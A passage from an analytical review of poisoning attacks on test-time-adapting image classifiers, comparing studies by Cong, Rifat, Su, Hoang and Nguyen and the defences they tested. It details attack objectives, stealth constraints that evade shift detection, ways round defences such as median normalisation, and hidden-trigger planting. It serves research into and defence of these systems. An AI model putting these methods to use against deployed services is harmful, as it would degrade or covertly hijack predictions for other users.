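Predictions with high entropy tend to have a low p and therefore a high RPL loss, so the attacker can reuse the images made for TENT. RPL's loss covers a narrower range than TENT's. Between the confident and unsure predictions used earlier to illustrate entropy, it rises from about 0.02 to about 0.65, while TENT's rises from 0.11 to 1.08. Cong and colleagues suggest that this narrower range is why benign images improve RPL less than TENT and poisoned images harm it less.

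### How far accuracy fell

Cong and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 separate images after the model had processed the poisoned ones. The two sets never shared a batch, so the results show only the lasting change in the model, not the immediate effect of shared batch statistics.

The largest drop in accuracy the paper highlights is from 76.20% to 41.83% after 10 poisoned images. The paper's introduction attributes this drop to TTT, but its results section shows that the target was DUA, in a ResNet-50 classifying uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images. The poison was therefore plain Gaussian noise. Ten images were enough because DUA's update rule gives the first image a weight of about 0.10 and the tenth about 0.06, so after ten images roughly 55% of the model's statistics come from the attacker.

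The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images under all four methods. It includes a recovery test, in which benign images with the same kind of blur followed the poison.

| Target | Poisoned images | Before | After poison | Benign images that followed | After poison, then benign | After benign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 100 | 62.9% | 26.0% | 5,000 | 71.5% | 71.4% |
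| DUA | 100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 500 | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| TENT | 8,000 | 63.9% | 57.4% | 8,000 | 60.9% | 68.9% |
| RPL | 8,000 | 63.9% | 59.6% | 8,000 | 62.7% | 65.6% |

TTT and DUA update after every image, and 100 poisoned images were enough to seriously reduce their accuracy. TENT and RPL update once per batch of 200, and 40 fully poisoned batches lowered their accuracy by only 4 to 7 percentage points here. Cong and colleagues attribute TTT's weakness to the number of weights it changes, since it updates the whole shared part of the network while the other methods adjust only the normalisation layers. On uncorrupted images, the same poison did less harm to TTT, whose accuracy fell from 93.5% to 86.6%.

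Adaptation can lower a model's accuracy even without an attacker. When Cong and colleagues adapted DUA to benign images with very low contrast, its accuracy fell to 65.4% on uncorrupted images, about the same as after 100 poisoned images, and to 39.3% on blurred ones. DUA fits the model to its recent inputs, and Gaussian noise is a natural kind of corruption, so the attack on DUA is better understood as adapting the model to the wrong conditions for other users than as manipulating it precisely.

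### Poison mixed with benign inputs

A real service would receive benign inputs alongside the poison. Cong and colleagues tested a stream of 100 images, each with a fixed chance of being poisoned. TTT's accuracy on uncorrupted images fell from 93.4% with no poison to 88.5% when half the stream was poisoned and 86.6% when four-fifths was. A TENT model lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on uncorrupted images and 11.6 on low-contrast ones when a fifth of its stream was poisoned.

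The order in which the images arrived mattered more. DUA classified 66.2% of blurred images correctly when 500 poisoned images came before 500 benign ones, and 44.4% when the benign images came first.

Earlier benign inputs protect DUA because the weight of each new image shrinks to about 0.5% over time. Twenty poisoned images cut a newly deployed model's accuracy on uncorrupted images from 93.0% to 77.5%. After 500 benign images, the same 20 reduced it only from 91.8% to 91.4%, although 500 poisoned images still reduced it to 61.1%. The result with 10 images therefore applies to a newly deployed model. TTT lacks this protection, and after it had adapted to 5,000 benign images, 100 poisoned ones still cut its accuracy on blurred images from 71.4% to 48.8%.

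Benign images that arrive after the poison can repair the damage. As the table shows, TTT and DUA recover almost exactly the accuracy they would have had without an attack. But TTT recovers slowly. After 100 poisoned images, 50 benign ones raised its accuracy on blurred images only from 26.0% to 29.5%, and 500 raised it to 57.4%. Cong and colleagues conclude that recovery is inevitable and leave the question of irreversible damage to later work. However, their results for TENT and RPL don't show full recovery. Even after as many benign images as poisoned ones, both models remained well below their accuracy without the poison.

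The paper's published version includes two concerns from its reviewers. The attack assumes that many users update one shared model, which is plausible for cars that identify road signs but not for every service. The experiments also cover a short window in which the attacker sends many images, so the poisoned share of traffic could be much smaller over a longer period. *R.I.P* (2024) describes another black-box attack, which reuses incorrect predictions to make a continually adapting model collapse over time.

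### Four defences against the poisoned images

Cong and colleagues tested four defences on a TTT model that had received 100 poisoned images, and measured its accuracy on foggy images. Three of the defences alter every incoming image to try to destroy the attacker's changes.

The first rounds brightness to fewer levels, using 4 or 2 bits per colour instead of the usual 8. The second resizes each image at random and pads it with black pixels, and the third applies JPEG compression. Under all three, accuracy still fell as poison accumulated, and stronger compression lowered it further. Cong and colleagues don't explain these failures in detail, but the attack's design suggests some reasons. At 4 bits, neighbouring brightness levels are 17/255 apart, so a change of 32/255 easily survives the rounding. The attacker's search already included random resizing, so it favours changes that still work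 after resizing.

With the fourth defence, adversarial training, 100 poisoned images no longer reduced accuracy. The developers generate poisoned images during the original training and teach the model to classify both their content and their rotation correctly. However, the model was less accurate on benign images, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long, even with a shortened version of the attacker's search. Cong and colleagues judged this unrealistic for larger models.

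### An attack without labels

An operator could also limit this kind of attack by resetting the model often, before damage builds up. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) point this out in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* and return to attacks within a single batch. They object to a different assumption, that the attacker knows the correct labels of other people's images. When they replaced those labels with the model's own predictions, the Distribution Invading Attack raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to only 20.7%, compared with 33.6% when it had the correct labels. The model's predictions on corrupted images are often wrong, so they guide the attack's search poorly.

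The Feature Collapse Attack needs no labels, but it requires much more than queries. The attacker reads the model's current weights and the benign images in the batch, and can alter 40 of the batch's 200 images by up to 8/255 per pixel.

Rifat and colleagues start from the robust risk R, the chance that a prediction is wrong or that a small change to the input could make it wrong. They rewrite it as

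R = P(F(X) ≠ Y) + P(a small change to X alters F(X)) · P(Y = F(X) | X)

where F(X) is the model's prediction and Y the correct label. The purpose of the rewriting is to separate the parts that depend on the label, so that the attacker can estimate each one. The proof assumes that whether a prediction is easy to change is independent of whether it is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a small change could alter 30% of its predictions. The formula gives a risk of 0.20 + 0.30 · 0.80 = 0.44. But predictions that are easy to change are often less reliable. If only half of them are right, the true risk is 0.20 + 0.30 · 0.50 = 0.35. The formula is therefore a guide for designing an attack rather than an exact identity.

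Rifat and colleagues estimate the parts without labels by using *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The features in the network's last hidden layer cluster tightly around one average per class, the class averages are equally far from the overall average, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average. An image whose features are far from every class average is therefore more likely to be misclassified, whatever its correct label.

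The attacker chooses the malicious images to maximise a sum over the benign ones:

L = Σ_i [ d(h_i, c_i) − d(h_i, g) + p_i · d(h_i, h′_i) ]

Here d is a distance, h_i is the feature vector of benign image i, and c_i is the average feature vector of the class that the model predicts for it. The first term pushes the features away from that average to make errors more likely. But the attacker must compute the class averages from a small batch with unreliable predictions, so the second term also pulls the features towards the batch's overall average g, where classes are harder to tell apart. The third term rewards large shifts between the features before the update, h_i, and those after it, h′_i. Its weight p_i is the model's confidence in its prediction, used as an estimate of the probability that the prediction is right.

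The attacker's search runs for 100 steps. In each step, the attacker adds the current changes to the malicious images, runs the adaptation update on a copy of the model, measures L and adjusts the pixels. Unlike the Distribution Invading Attack, this search includes the weight update.

The table shows the error on benign images under TENT. The second-to-last column uses the entropy loss of Cong and colleagues, which barely works in this single-batch setting.

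| Benchmark | No attack | Distribution Invading, with labels | Distribution Invading, predicted labels | Entropy loss | Feature Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.7% | 33.6% | 20.7% | 20.8% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.4% | 62.6% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 42.3% | 50.7% | 45.1% | – | 50.6% |

The attack without labels did as much damage as the one with labels on two benchmarks, and more on CIFAR-10-C. Rifat and colleagues think this advantage disappears on datasets with more classes because neural collapse holds less well there. The results were similar for the four other adaptation methods they tested. When the attacker had only the model's initial weights, the error on CIFAR-10-C under TENT fell by just two percentage points, to 36.0%.

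Tests of the separate terms only partly support the theory. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT's error rose to 20.9% with the first term alone, 23.0% with the second and 33.1% with the third. The third term, which makes the features change as much as possible during the update, causes most of the damage, and it would make sense even without neural collapse. Adding the other two terms to it raises the error by about five points.

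### Existing defences against Feature Collapse

Most malicious images again had low entropy, so entropy filters gave little protection. SoTTA, an adaptation method that filters its inputs, had an error of 38.4% on CIFAR-10-C under attack, slightly above TENT's 38.0%. SoTTA also tries to defend against large, noisy gradients by keeping the weights in regions where small changes hardly affect the loss, but the malicious images produced gradients about as large as those from benign images. Mixing in the statistics stored during training helped somewhat. With a weight of 0.8 on the stored values, TENT's error under attack fell to 33.6%, still far above the 19.7% without an attack.

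More surprisingly, MedBN, the defence that replaces the mean with the median, did little to prevent the loss of accuracy. Park and colleagues had tested it against attackers who computed gradients through the median, and those gradients carry little information. Rifat and colleagues instead crafted the images on a copy of the model with ordinary batch normalisation and sent them to a model with MedBN. The defence's earlier success therefore came partly from hindering the attacker's search, which is easy to get around. This test measured indiscriminate damage on CIFAR-10-C, against which MedBN had already given less protection than against targeted attacks.

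Adversarial training again worked best. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack raised the TENT error of an adversarially trained model only from 16.2% to 18.0%, or to 20.1% under a different kind of limit on the pixel changes. On CIFAR-100-C, however, the adversarially trained model had an error of 41.6% without any attack, compared with 30.9% for a standard model. An operator would have to accept more errors on benign inputs to guard against attacks that might not happen.

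### When adapting models share updates

Poisoning can also spread between models that share updates. In federated learning, many devices, called clients, update their own copies of a model, and a server combines the updates into a new shared version without seeing the data. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) simulated ten clients that adapted with TENT. Five were malicious, and half the images in each of their batches were poisoned. The attacker sees only the shared model that the server sends out, and uses its past versions to predict the next one. When the server averaged the updates, accuracy for the honest clients fell from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C and from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C. Without sharing, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 68.6% when all ten clients were honest and 67.2% for the five honest ones in the attack scenario. This small gap probably reflects differences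 between clients, since poison could not have reached the honest ones. With sharing, the entropy loss of Cong and colleagues was nearly as damaging, leaving honest clients at 56.9% on CIFAR-100-C. Malicious control of half the clients is a strong assumption, and Iftee and colleagues did not test aggregation rules designed to resist malicious updates.

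## How much damage remains when the attacker is realistically limited

Su and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the danger by assuming too powerful an attacker. They propose four limits. The attacker may know the model's architecture and initial weights, but not its current weights. The attacker cannot see other users' inputs. Every input the attacker sends counts against a budget, even a harmless one sent only to learn how the model responds. The poisoned inputs must arrive while the model is already adapting to other users' inputs, and they may make up only part of the stream.

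The Distribution Invading Attack breaks the first two limits, and also the third if the attacker has to query the live model during the search. TePA stays within the first two, but Su and colleagues object that its poison all arrives before the benign inputs. This objection is only partly fair, because Cong and colleagues also tested TePA on streams that mixed poisoned and benign inputs. TePA's attacker is also more limited in one respect, because it needs neither the initial weights nor the model's answers, both of which the attack by Su and colleagues uses.

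### An attack that stays within the limits

The attacker begins with a copy of the released model as a surrogate. Each time the attacker submits a poisoned batch, the service returns its class probabilities p for every image. The attacker then adjusts the surrogate until its own probabilities q are close to them, by minimising

½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)], where KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The attacker takes ten gradient steps on the surrogate after each batch, which keeps it close to the changing target. The poisoned images also serve as probes, so these updates need no extra queries. The method wouldn't work as described against a service that returns only the top predicted label.

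The attacker also needs a substitute for the benign images that Wu and colleagues used in their search. Su and colleagues first tried the attacker's own clean images. The search found an easy way to disturb these images through the shared batch statistics, but this doesn't affect benign images that arrive in a separate batch. The clean images also used up half of the budget.

They therefore dropped the clean images and measured the attack loss on the poisoned images themselves. The idea is that a model that learns the wrong lesson from a poisoned image will apply it to benign images with similar features. Without a further constraint, however, the search produced images whose features were far from those of benign ones. So at each normalisation layer, the attacker fits one bell curve to the features of the clean image and another to those of its poisoned version, and penalises the KL divergence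 between the two. For curves with a variance of 1, shifting the mean by 0.5 costs 0.125 and shifting it by 2 costs 2. The full objective is

minimise L_attack + (1/L) Σ_l λ_l · KL_l

where L is the number of layers. Each λ_l starts at zero and keeps growing while its layer shows a gap, so the search can't ignore any layer for long.

Su and colleagues justify this by arguing from learning theory that the average attack loss would be the same on poisoned and benign images if both had the same distribution. The argument is loose because matching means and covariances doesn't make two distributions identical, and the constraint deliberately excludes the final features, which the attack has to change.

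### Two kinds of poison

The *high-entropy attack* aims for a prediction that gives the correct class a probability of zero and splits the rest equally among the wrong classes. With ten classes, each wrong class gets 1/9. Cong and colleagues had maximised entropy, which gives every class 1/10, including the correct one. The difference matters because TENT makes the model more confident, and if the correct class has almost no probability, the model can only become more confident in a wrong one.

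Su and colleagues also attribute the damage to the large gradients that uncertain images produce. This can't apply to an image that matches the target exactly. The derivative of the entropy H with respect to the model's raw score for class c is −p_c(log p_c + H), which is zero for every class when nine of them each have a probability of 1/9. The harm presumably comes from images that narrowly miss the target, where one wrong class is slightly ahead and the update widens its lead.

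Filters that discard uncertain inputs can stop this kind of poison, so the *low-entropy attack* makes the model confidently wrong instead. Maximising the error alone tends to push every image towards the same class. The model then collapses onto that class, or the adaptation method gives those images less weight because their predictions lack variety. To avoid this, the attacker keeps a running record of which classes the model confuses and assigns each class a different wrong label, choosing the easiest set of confusions overall. For example, if cats get the label "dog", no other class can. This requires correct labels only for the attacker's own images.

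### What the attacks did to seven adaptation methods

Su and colleagues used corrupted images at the highest severity. By default, they poisoned half of all inputs and let each pixel change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range (about 77/255), more than twice the limit in TePA and almost ten times the limit in the Feature Collapse Attack. They argue that heavy corruption helps to hide the changes. They describe the poison as whole batches placed between benign ones, either at regular intervals or concentrated in a short period. Because the attacker's images are never in the same batch as other people's, they can do harm only through lasting changes to the model, not through shared batch statistics.

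Besides TENT and RPL, they tested five more elaborate methods:

- *EATA* combines an entropy filter with a penalty on changes to important weights, much like the penalty in elastic weight consolidation.
- *TTAC* updates the whole feature extractor so that the features of test images match those of the training data, both overall and class by class.
- *SAR* filters out unreliable inputs and looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss.
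- *CoTTA* keeps two copies of the model. A "student" learns from each batch, and a "teacher", whose weights are a slow running average of the student's, supplies the pseudo-labels. CoTTA also uses randomly altered versions of each image and occasionally restores some weights to their released values.
- *ROID* gives more weight to certain and varied predictions, and continually mixes the released weights back into the model.

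The table shows the error on benign images when the poison was evenly spread. The fourth column gives the most damaging of several earlier attacks, which Su and colleagues adapted to the same limits.

| Benchmark | Method | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 19.7% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | RPL | 21.0% | 26.6% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
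| CIFAR-10-C | EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | TTAC | 17.4% | 18.7% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | SAR | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet-C | TENT | 63.5% | 75.4% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-C | SAR | 61.3% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet-C | CoTTA | 63.0% | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.8% |
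| ImageNet-C | ROID | 53.4% | 59.9% | 57.1% | 57.7% |

A model that never adapts has an error of 43.8% on CIFAR-10-C. Under attack, TENT and RPL do much worse and EATA slightly worse, so an operator who expected this much poison would do better not to adapt than to use any of the three. The same attacks barely affect CoTTA and ROID. EATA and TTAC each resist the high-entropy images fairly well but are much more vulnerable to the low-entropy ones, which is why the attacker needs both kinds of poison.

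The results differ on ImageNet-C, where no attack made any of the four methods worse than the unadapted model, whose error is 82.1%. But CoTTA and ROID also look less secure there, and the simplest attack harmed them most. It maximises the classification error on the attacker's own images using only the initial weights, with no updated surrogate and no constraint on the features. When the attacker concentrated this poison in a short period, CoTTA's error rose from 62.5% to 72.4%. CoTTA's resistance to the two new attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would resist others.

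TENT is a poor baseline on CIFAR-100-C because its error without an attack was 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted model. The high-entropy attack raised TENT's error to 92.1%, but one of the earlier attacks lowered it to 33.9%. CoTTA's error stayed between 32% and 33% under every attack.

### Which limits cost the attacker most

Hiding the current weights gives little protection. Su and colleagues repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10-C with the true weights in place of the surrogate. The high-entropy attack on TENT did no better, producing an error of 73.6%. The low-entropy attack did better, with error rising from 54.1% to 56.8% against TENT and from 45.2% to 52.3% against EATA. Even an attacker who never updated the surrogate could raise TENT's error to 63.0% with high-entropy images and no feature constraint.

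The constraint matters mainly for the low-entropy attack, which uses confidently misclassified images. It raised TENT's error under this attack from 20.2%, almost the same as with no attack, to 54.1%. Under the high-entropy attack, it raised TENT's error by only about one percentage point, though the increase was larger for methods that filter their inputs.

The attacker's share of the stream makes a much larger difference. These are the errors on CIFAR-10-C when Su and colleagues reduced it, using the more damaging attack for each method:

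| Method and attack | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, high-entropy | 39.2% | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| EATA, low-entropy | 22.2% | 28.3% | 45.2% |
| SAR, low-entropy | 19.9% | 21.3% | 26.8% |

An attacker who controls a tenth of the stream still doubles TENT's error but adds only about four points to EATA's and one to SAR's. A popular service would receive far more benign traffic than most attackers could send, so the attacker's share of the stream in the main results is extreme, despite the emphasis on realism.

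### Adding defences one at a time

CoTTA combines several safeguards, so we can't tell from its low error which of them protects it. Su and colleagues started from plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and added possible defences in turn, with half the stream poisoned.

| Defences | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
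| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and weight averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |

The *entropy threshold* lets the model learn only from images whose entropy is below 0.05 · log K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is about 0.115, so the model must give roughly 98% of the probability to one class. This excludes most of the high-entropy poison and halves the error it causes. Low-entropy poison is designed to pass the filter, so the threshold helps much less against it.

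*Augmentation* makes random changes to each image, such as colour shifts, rotations and flips, and trains the model to give the same prediction for both versions. These changes are likely to disrupt the poison because the attacker tuned it to an exact arrangement of pixels. Training on the altered image then moves the model back towards the prediction it would have made without the poison. This step brought the largest improvement against the low-entropy attack, from 46.2% to 24.0%.

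*Weight averaging* uses a teacher, as in CoTTA. After each batch, the teacher's weights change according to

teacher ← 0.999 · teacher + 0.001 · student

If ten poisoned batches moved the student to a bad set of weights and kept it there, the teacher would move only 1% of the way to those weights. A brief attack therefore has little effect on the teacher, which keeps correcting the student. But averaging mainly delays the harm, since the teacher would move 63% of the way after 1,000 such batches.

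*Random restoration* resets each weight to its released value with a probability of 1% at every update. Any change to a weight, harmful or useful, therefore has a 50% chance of being erased within 69 updates. The method helps considerably on its own but adds nothing once the other defences are in place.

With the first three defences, the error under attack is close to TENT's 19.7% without an attack. Su and colleagues added them in a fixed order, so the results don't show how well augmentation or averaging would work alone. There was little error left for averaging to reduce when it was added.

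### Attackers who plan around the defences

The poison in these tests targeted entropy minimisation, and only the low-entropy attack took a defence into account. It anticipated the threshold and was by far the more successful attack once the threshold was in place. An attacker who expected augmentation could include random alterations in the search, as Cong and colleagues did with resizing, and keep only the changes that still work after them. Su and colleagues did not report such a test, so the figure of about 20% is best read as the error under an attacker who doesn't know about augmentation and averaging.

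Augmentation can even help an attacker. In *R.I.P*, a black-box attack on continually adapting models by Hoang, Vo and Do, the attacker has only a set of labelled images from one class and the model's predicted labels. The attacker submits the images, then resubmits, unchanged, the ones the model gets wrong, so the model trains on its own mistakes each time. If the model also trains on altered versions of these images, each mistake spreads to a wider region around the image, and neighbouring classes gradually take over the victim class. In a simple simulation with two overlapping bell curves, the model collapsed onto one class only when the attacker reused mistakes and the model used augmentation. Without augmentation, the boundary between the classes moved but the model did not collapse.

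This explains why the same technique can be the best defence in one study and the main weakness in the other. Random alterations disrupt finely tuned pixel changes, but the attack here uses no such changes. If the model gets an ordinary image wrong, it usually still gets it wrong after the image is flipped or its colours are changed.

Hoang and colleagues ran the attack for 500 rounds of 64 images and averaged the error over all classes. Their results overlap with those of Su and colleagues on three methods:

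| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, reused mistakes | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, reused mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| EATA | 29.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| ROID | 28.4% | 37.2% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

CoTTA again holds up well, but ROID, one of the two most robust methods against pixel-level poison, does not. On CIFAR-100-C, ROID and EATA ended up with higher error than the unadapted model's 39.4%. Hoang and colleagues credit CoTTA's resistance to its teacher, whose pseudo-labels are more often right. In their tests, slower averaging reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. A serious limitation of the attack is that the attacker has to occupy the stream for a long time, which the fourth limit of Su and colleagues rules out.

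Other evidence also weakens the case for relying on averaging. Iftee and colleagues tested the high-entropy attack, with a similar feature constraint, on models that share updates. Honest clients lost 6.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with CoTTA and 3.2 with TENT, a difference they attribute to the larger number of weights that CoTTA updates. Part of the gap has another cause, because CoTTA's accuracy was 3.3 points lower for honest clients even without sharing, when no poison could reach them. Measured against that baseline, sharing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with CoTTA and 3.0 with TENT. The ranking is not clearly reversed, but CoTTA no longer has a large advantage.

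A slow average can also lose accuracy without an attacker. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that on a long CIFAR-10-C stream in batches of ten, CoTTA was only 23.8% accurate, compared with 56.5% for a model that never adapts. Errors build up in the teacher, which passes them back to the student as labels. A variant with an "intransigent" teacher, designed to prevent this build-up, reached 69.7%.

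Koziak and Guo (2026) refine the use of augmentation as a defence in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. They create several blurred or otherwise smoothed versions of each image, then measure how well the features of each version, including the original, agree with those of all the others. They discard the version that agrees least, which may be the original, and let the model learn from a weighted average of the remaining predictions. This assumes that smoothing weakens the attacker's changes, so that the original differs most from the rest. They report better resistance on three image benchmarks, but against images that the attacker had prepared in advance on a surrogate model. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could look for coarser changes that survive it, and the versions might then agree on the wrong answer.

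### Whether earlier studies overstated the risk

Su and colleagues conclude that adapting models are "more robust than previously believed", which fits their results for the earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error across the seven methods was 18.3% with no attack and 20.1% under their version of the Distribution Invading Attack. But in that version the poison came in separate batches, so the attack lost its main advantage, the shared batch statistics. The attacker also had to leave half of their own images clean as stand-ins for the benign ones. The attack's failure shows that it depends on sharing a batch, but leaves open whether models are safe when users do share one, as they might in any service that groups incoming requests.

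By contrast, the new attacks raised the average error to about 36% under the same limits, roughly double the error without an attack. Su and colleagues also acknowledge this, and describe their results as evidence of significant risk. The differences between methods are much larger than the effect of hiding the weights, so a single verdict on the robustness of test-time adaptation is not very informative.

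Rifat and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion for an attacker who can see the other images in the batch. When the attacker had only the initial weights and poisoned a fifth of the batch, the Feature Collapse Attack raised error on CIFAR-10-C from 23.1% to 37.4% for EATA and from 19.7% to 34.8% for SAR. With the same share of poison and a far looser limit on pixel changes, Su and colleagues reached 28.3% for EATA and 21.3% for SAR. The networks and test images differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, both studies found that hiding the current weights from the attacker usually lowers the resulting error by only a few percentage points. The larger difference between the studies is whether the attacker shares a batch with the victims and can see their inputs.

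The later paper *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) keeps the stricter assumption that the attacker cannot see anyone else's inputs, but drops the separate batches. The attacker knows only the initial model, and the service processes the attacker's images together with the victims' images.

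## A hidden trigger planted through test-time inputs

An operator who lacks the correct labels can't measure an adapting model's accuracy, but can still count how often it predicts each label. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that reads chest X-rays and normally predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients. If that share rises to 5% in January, something has changed, even if nobody yet knows which patients are ill. The paper detects such changes with a standard statistical test that compares the predicted labels on new and old data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways to detect a shift in the data and found that tests using a trained classifier to condense each input worked best.

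Such a check could expose an attack that pushes a whole class towards one label. If a batch holds 200 images from ten equally common classes and the attack makes the model label every cat a dog, predictions of "dog" double from 20 to 40 and predictions of "cat" fall to zero. Nguyen and Nguyen propose a *sample-wise targeted attack*, which gives the target label only to images with the attacker's trigger, whatever their class. If one image from each class carries the trigger, predictions of "dog" rise from 20 to 29 and every other class loses one. That is about two standard deviations above the expected count, so it could pass for chance in one batch, but not if it happened in every batch. Nguyen and Nguyen use the term *distributional stealth* for keeping such statistics, which need no labels, close to normal.

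### Three kinds of input in one batch

Each batch mixes the attacker's images, the victims' images (some with the trigger) and benign images from other users. The service updates the model on the whole batch, then returns the updated model's predictions. The attacker knows only the initial model, perhaps from a public download, and doesn't know the adaptation method. The attacker also doesn't use the service's predictions, unlike the attacker in the study by Su and colleagues.

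The trigger gets into the victims' images before they reach the service. The attacker might stick a patch on an object that other people photograph, or put a mark in digital content that a victim's application later submits. The attacker's own images carry small pixel changes that make the model respond to the trigger, and they don't need to contain the trigger itself.

The attack requires both kinds of image in the same batch. If the trigger were a sticker on a road sign, the attacker's images would have to arrive at about the same time as a passing car's photograph of the sign.

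### Rehearsing on the public model

The attacker prepares the pixel changes on a copy of the initial model, using only their own images. At each of 500 steps, the attacker randomly assigns 5% to 20% of the images to serve as victims, which receive the trigger, and 40% to 60% to carry the pixel changes. The rest serve as benign inputs. Because the mix varies, the pixel changes have to work in many different batches.

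The attacker measures two losses on each practice batch:

L_attack = average of −log p(target label) over the images with the trigger

L_stealth = KL(p_clean ‖ p_attacked), computed on the benign images

Here p_clean is the predictions when the batch contains neither the trigger nor the pixel changes, and p_attacked is the predictions when it contains both. The first loss rewards predicting the target label, and the second penalises any side effect on untouched images.

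The pixel changes affect the other images in the batch through the shared mean and variance. All the images' values shift alike, but the shift can still affect images with the trigger differently, because the networks set negative values to zero after normalising. Suppose an activation normalises to −1.0 for an ordinary image and to −0.4 for the same image with the trigger. Both become zero, so the trigger has no effect. If the attacker's images lower the batch mean enough to add 0.7 to each value, the results are −0.3 and 0.3, and only the image with the trigger passes a nonzero value to the next layer.

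Nguyen and Nguyen's rehearsal only runs each practice batch through the initial weights and never updates them, although they describe it as a simulation of adaptation. The Distribution Invading Attack takes the same shortcut, and in both cases the attacker does not need to know the adaptation method.

### Giving priority to the attack

The gradients of the two losses conflicted in 99.9% of the steps, so a small step down one gradient would raise the other loss. This is expected because the attack works by changing statistics that all the images share, and the stealth loss penalises the effects on benign images.

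Adding the two losses together largely defeats the attack. On CIFAR-10-C, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the success rate was 87.4% for the attack loss alone and 37.7% for the sum. Two standard methods for reconciling conflicting gradients reached only 38.6% and 48.7%, because they treat both goals as equally important. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that a failed attack is worthless however well hidden it is, so they keep each update d close to the attack gradient a and let the stealth gradient c adjust it:

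maximise the smaller of a·d and c·d, subject to ‖d − a‖_M ≤ 0.5 ‖a‖

The products a·d and c·d estimate how much a small step along −d would lower each loss. The update therefore favours whichever goal is doing worse, but only within a limited region around a. The subscript M marks a modified distance, which gives more weight to movement from a towards c the wider the angle between the two gradients. This shrinks the region in that direction by a factor of √(1 + λ), where λ = κ(1 − s) and s is the cosine of the angle. On both CIFAR benchmarks, κ was 10, so at s = −0.5, λ is 15 and the region shrinks to a quarter of its extent in that direction. On ImageNet-C, κ was only 0.01, which shrinks it by at most 1%, so the modification can hardly have mattered there.

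They prove that a·d is always at least half of ‖a‖², which guarantees that a small enough step lowers the attack loss. Keeping the pixel changes within their limit can break this guarantee, but in practice only about 3% of steps failed to lower the loss. The complete method reached 91.0% in the comparison above, against 79.9% with ordinary distance. It also beat the attack loss alone, which is odd for a method with an added constraint, and the paper doesn't explain why.

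### How often the trigger worked

The main tests used batches of 200 images, half of them from the attacker, with pixel changes of up to 16/255. The trigger appeared in 5% of the images and was either a wave pattern across the whole image or a patch in each corner. The five adaptation methods were TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO, which also refines entropy minimisation.

For comparison, Nguyen and Nguyen also ran their rehearsal with the losses from two earlier attacks, the grey-box poisoning of Su and colleagues and the Feature Collapse Attack. In their original form, both attacks succeeded less than 9% of the time, as expected, since neither takes the trigger into account. The table gives the range of success rates across the five methods.

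| Benchmark | Trigger | No attack | Grey-box poisoning, adapted | Feature Collapse, adapted | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Wave | 2.9–3.1% | 22.8–37.7% | 52.0–63.3% | 89.6–95.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Patch | 2.8–3.6% | 32.7–60.6% | 50.2–59.0% | 79.3–93.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Wave | 0.1% | 30.2–41.9% | 43.7–54.5% | 66.9–81.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Patch | 0.8–1.0% | 64.8–77.8% | 71.0–80.8% | 88.0–93.5% |
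| ImageNet-C | Wave | 0–0.1% | 37.1–54.1% | 86.7–96.0% | 95.2–97.0% |
| ImageNet-C | Patch | 0.1% | 21.0–32.7% | 72.0–85.7% | 88.5–92.5% |

The new attack averages 88% over the whole table, close to the roughly 90% that the paper highlights. A trigger that warps the image almost invisibly also worked on CIFAR-10-C, with success rates between 81% and nearly 100%.

The attack's success also depends on the choice of network. The CIFAR results above come from a ResNet-32. With a ResNet-50, which has more normalisation layers, the wave trigger worked only 41% to 76% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. This is further evidence against the early idea that having more of these layers makes a network easier to attack.

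The tests also do not show whether the attack would work with physical triggers. They used triggers added digitally in fixed positions, whereas a sticker on an object would appear at varying sizes and angles.

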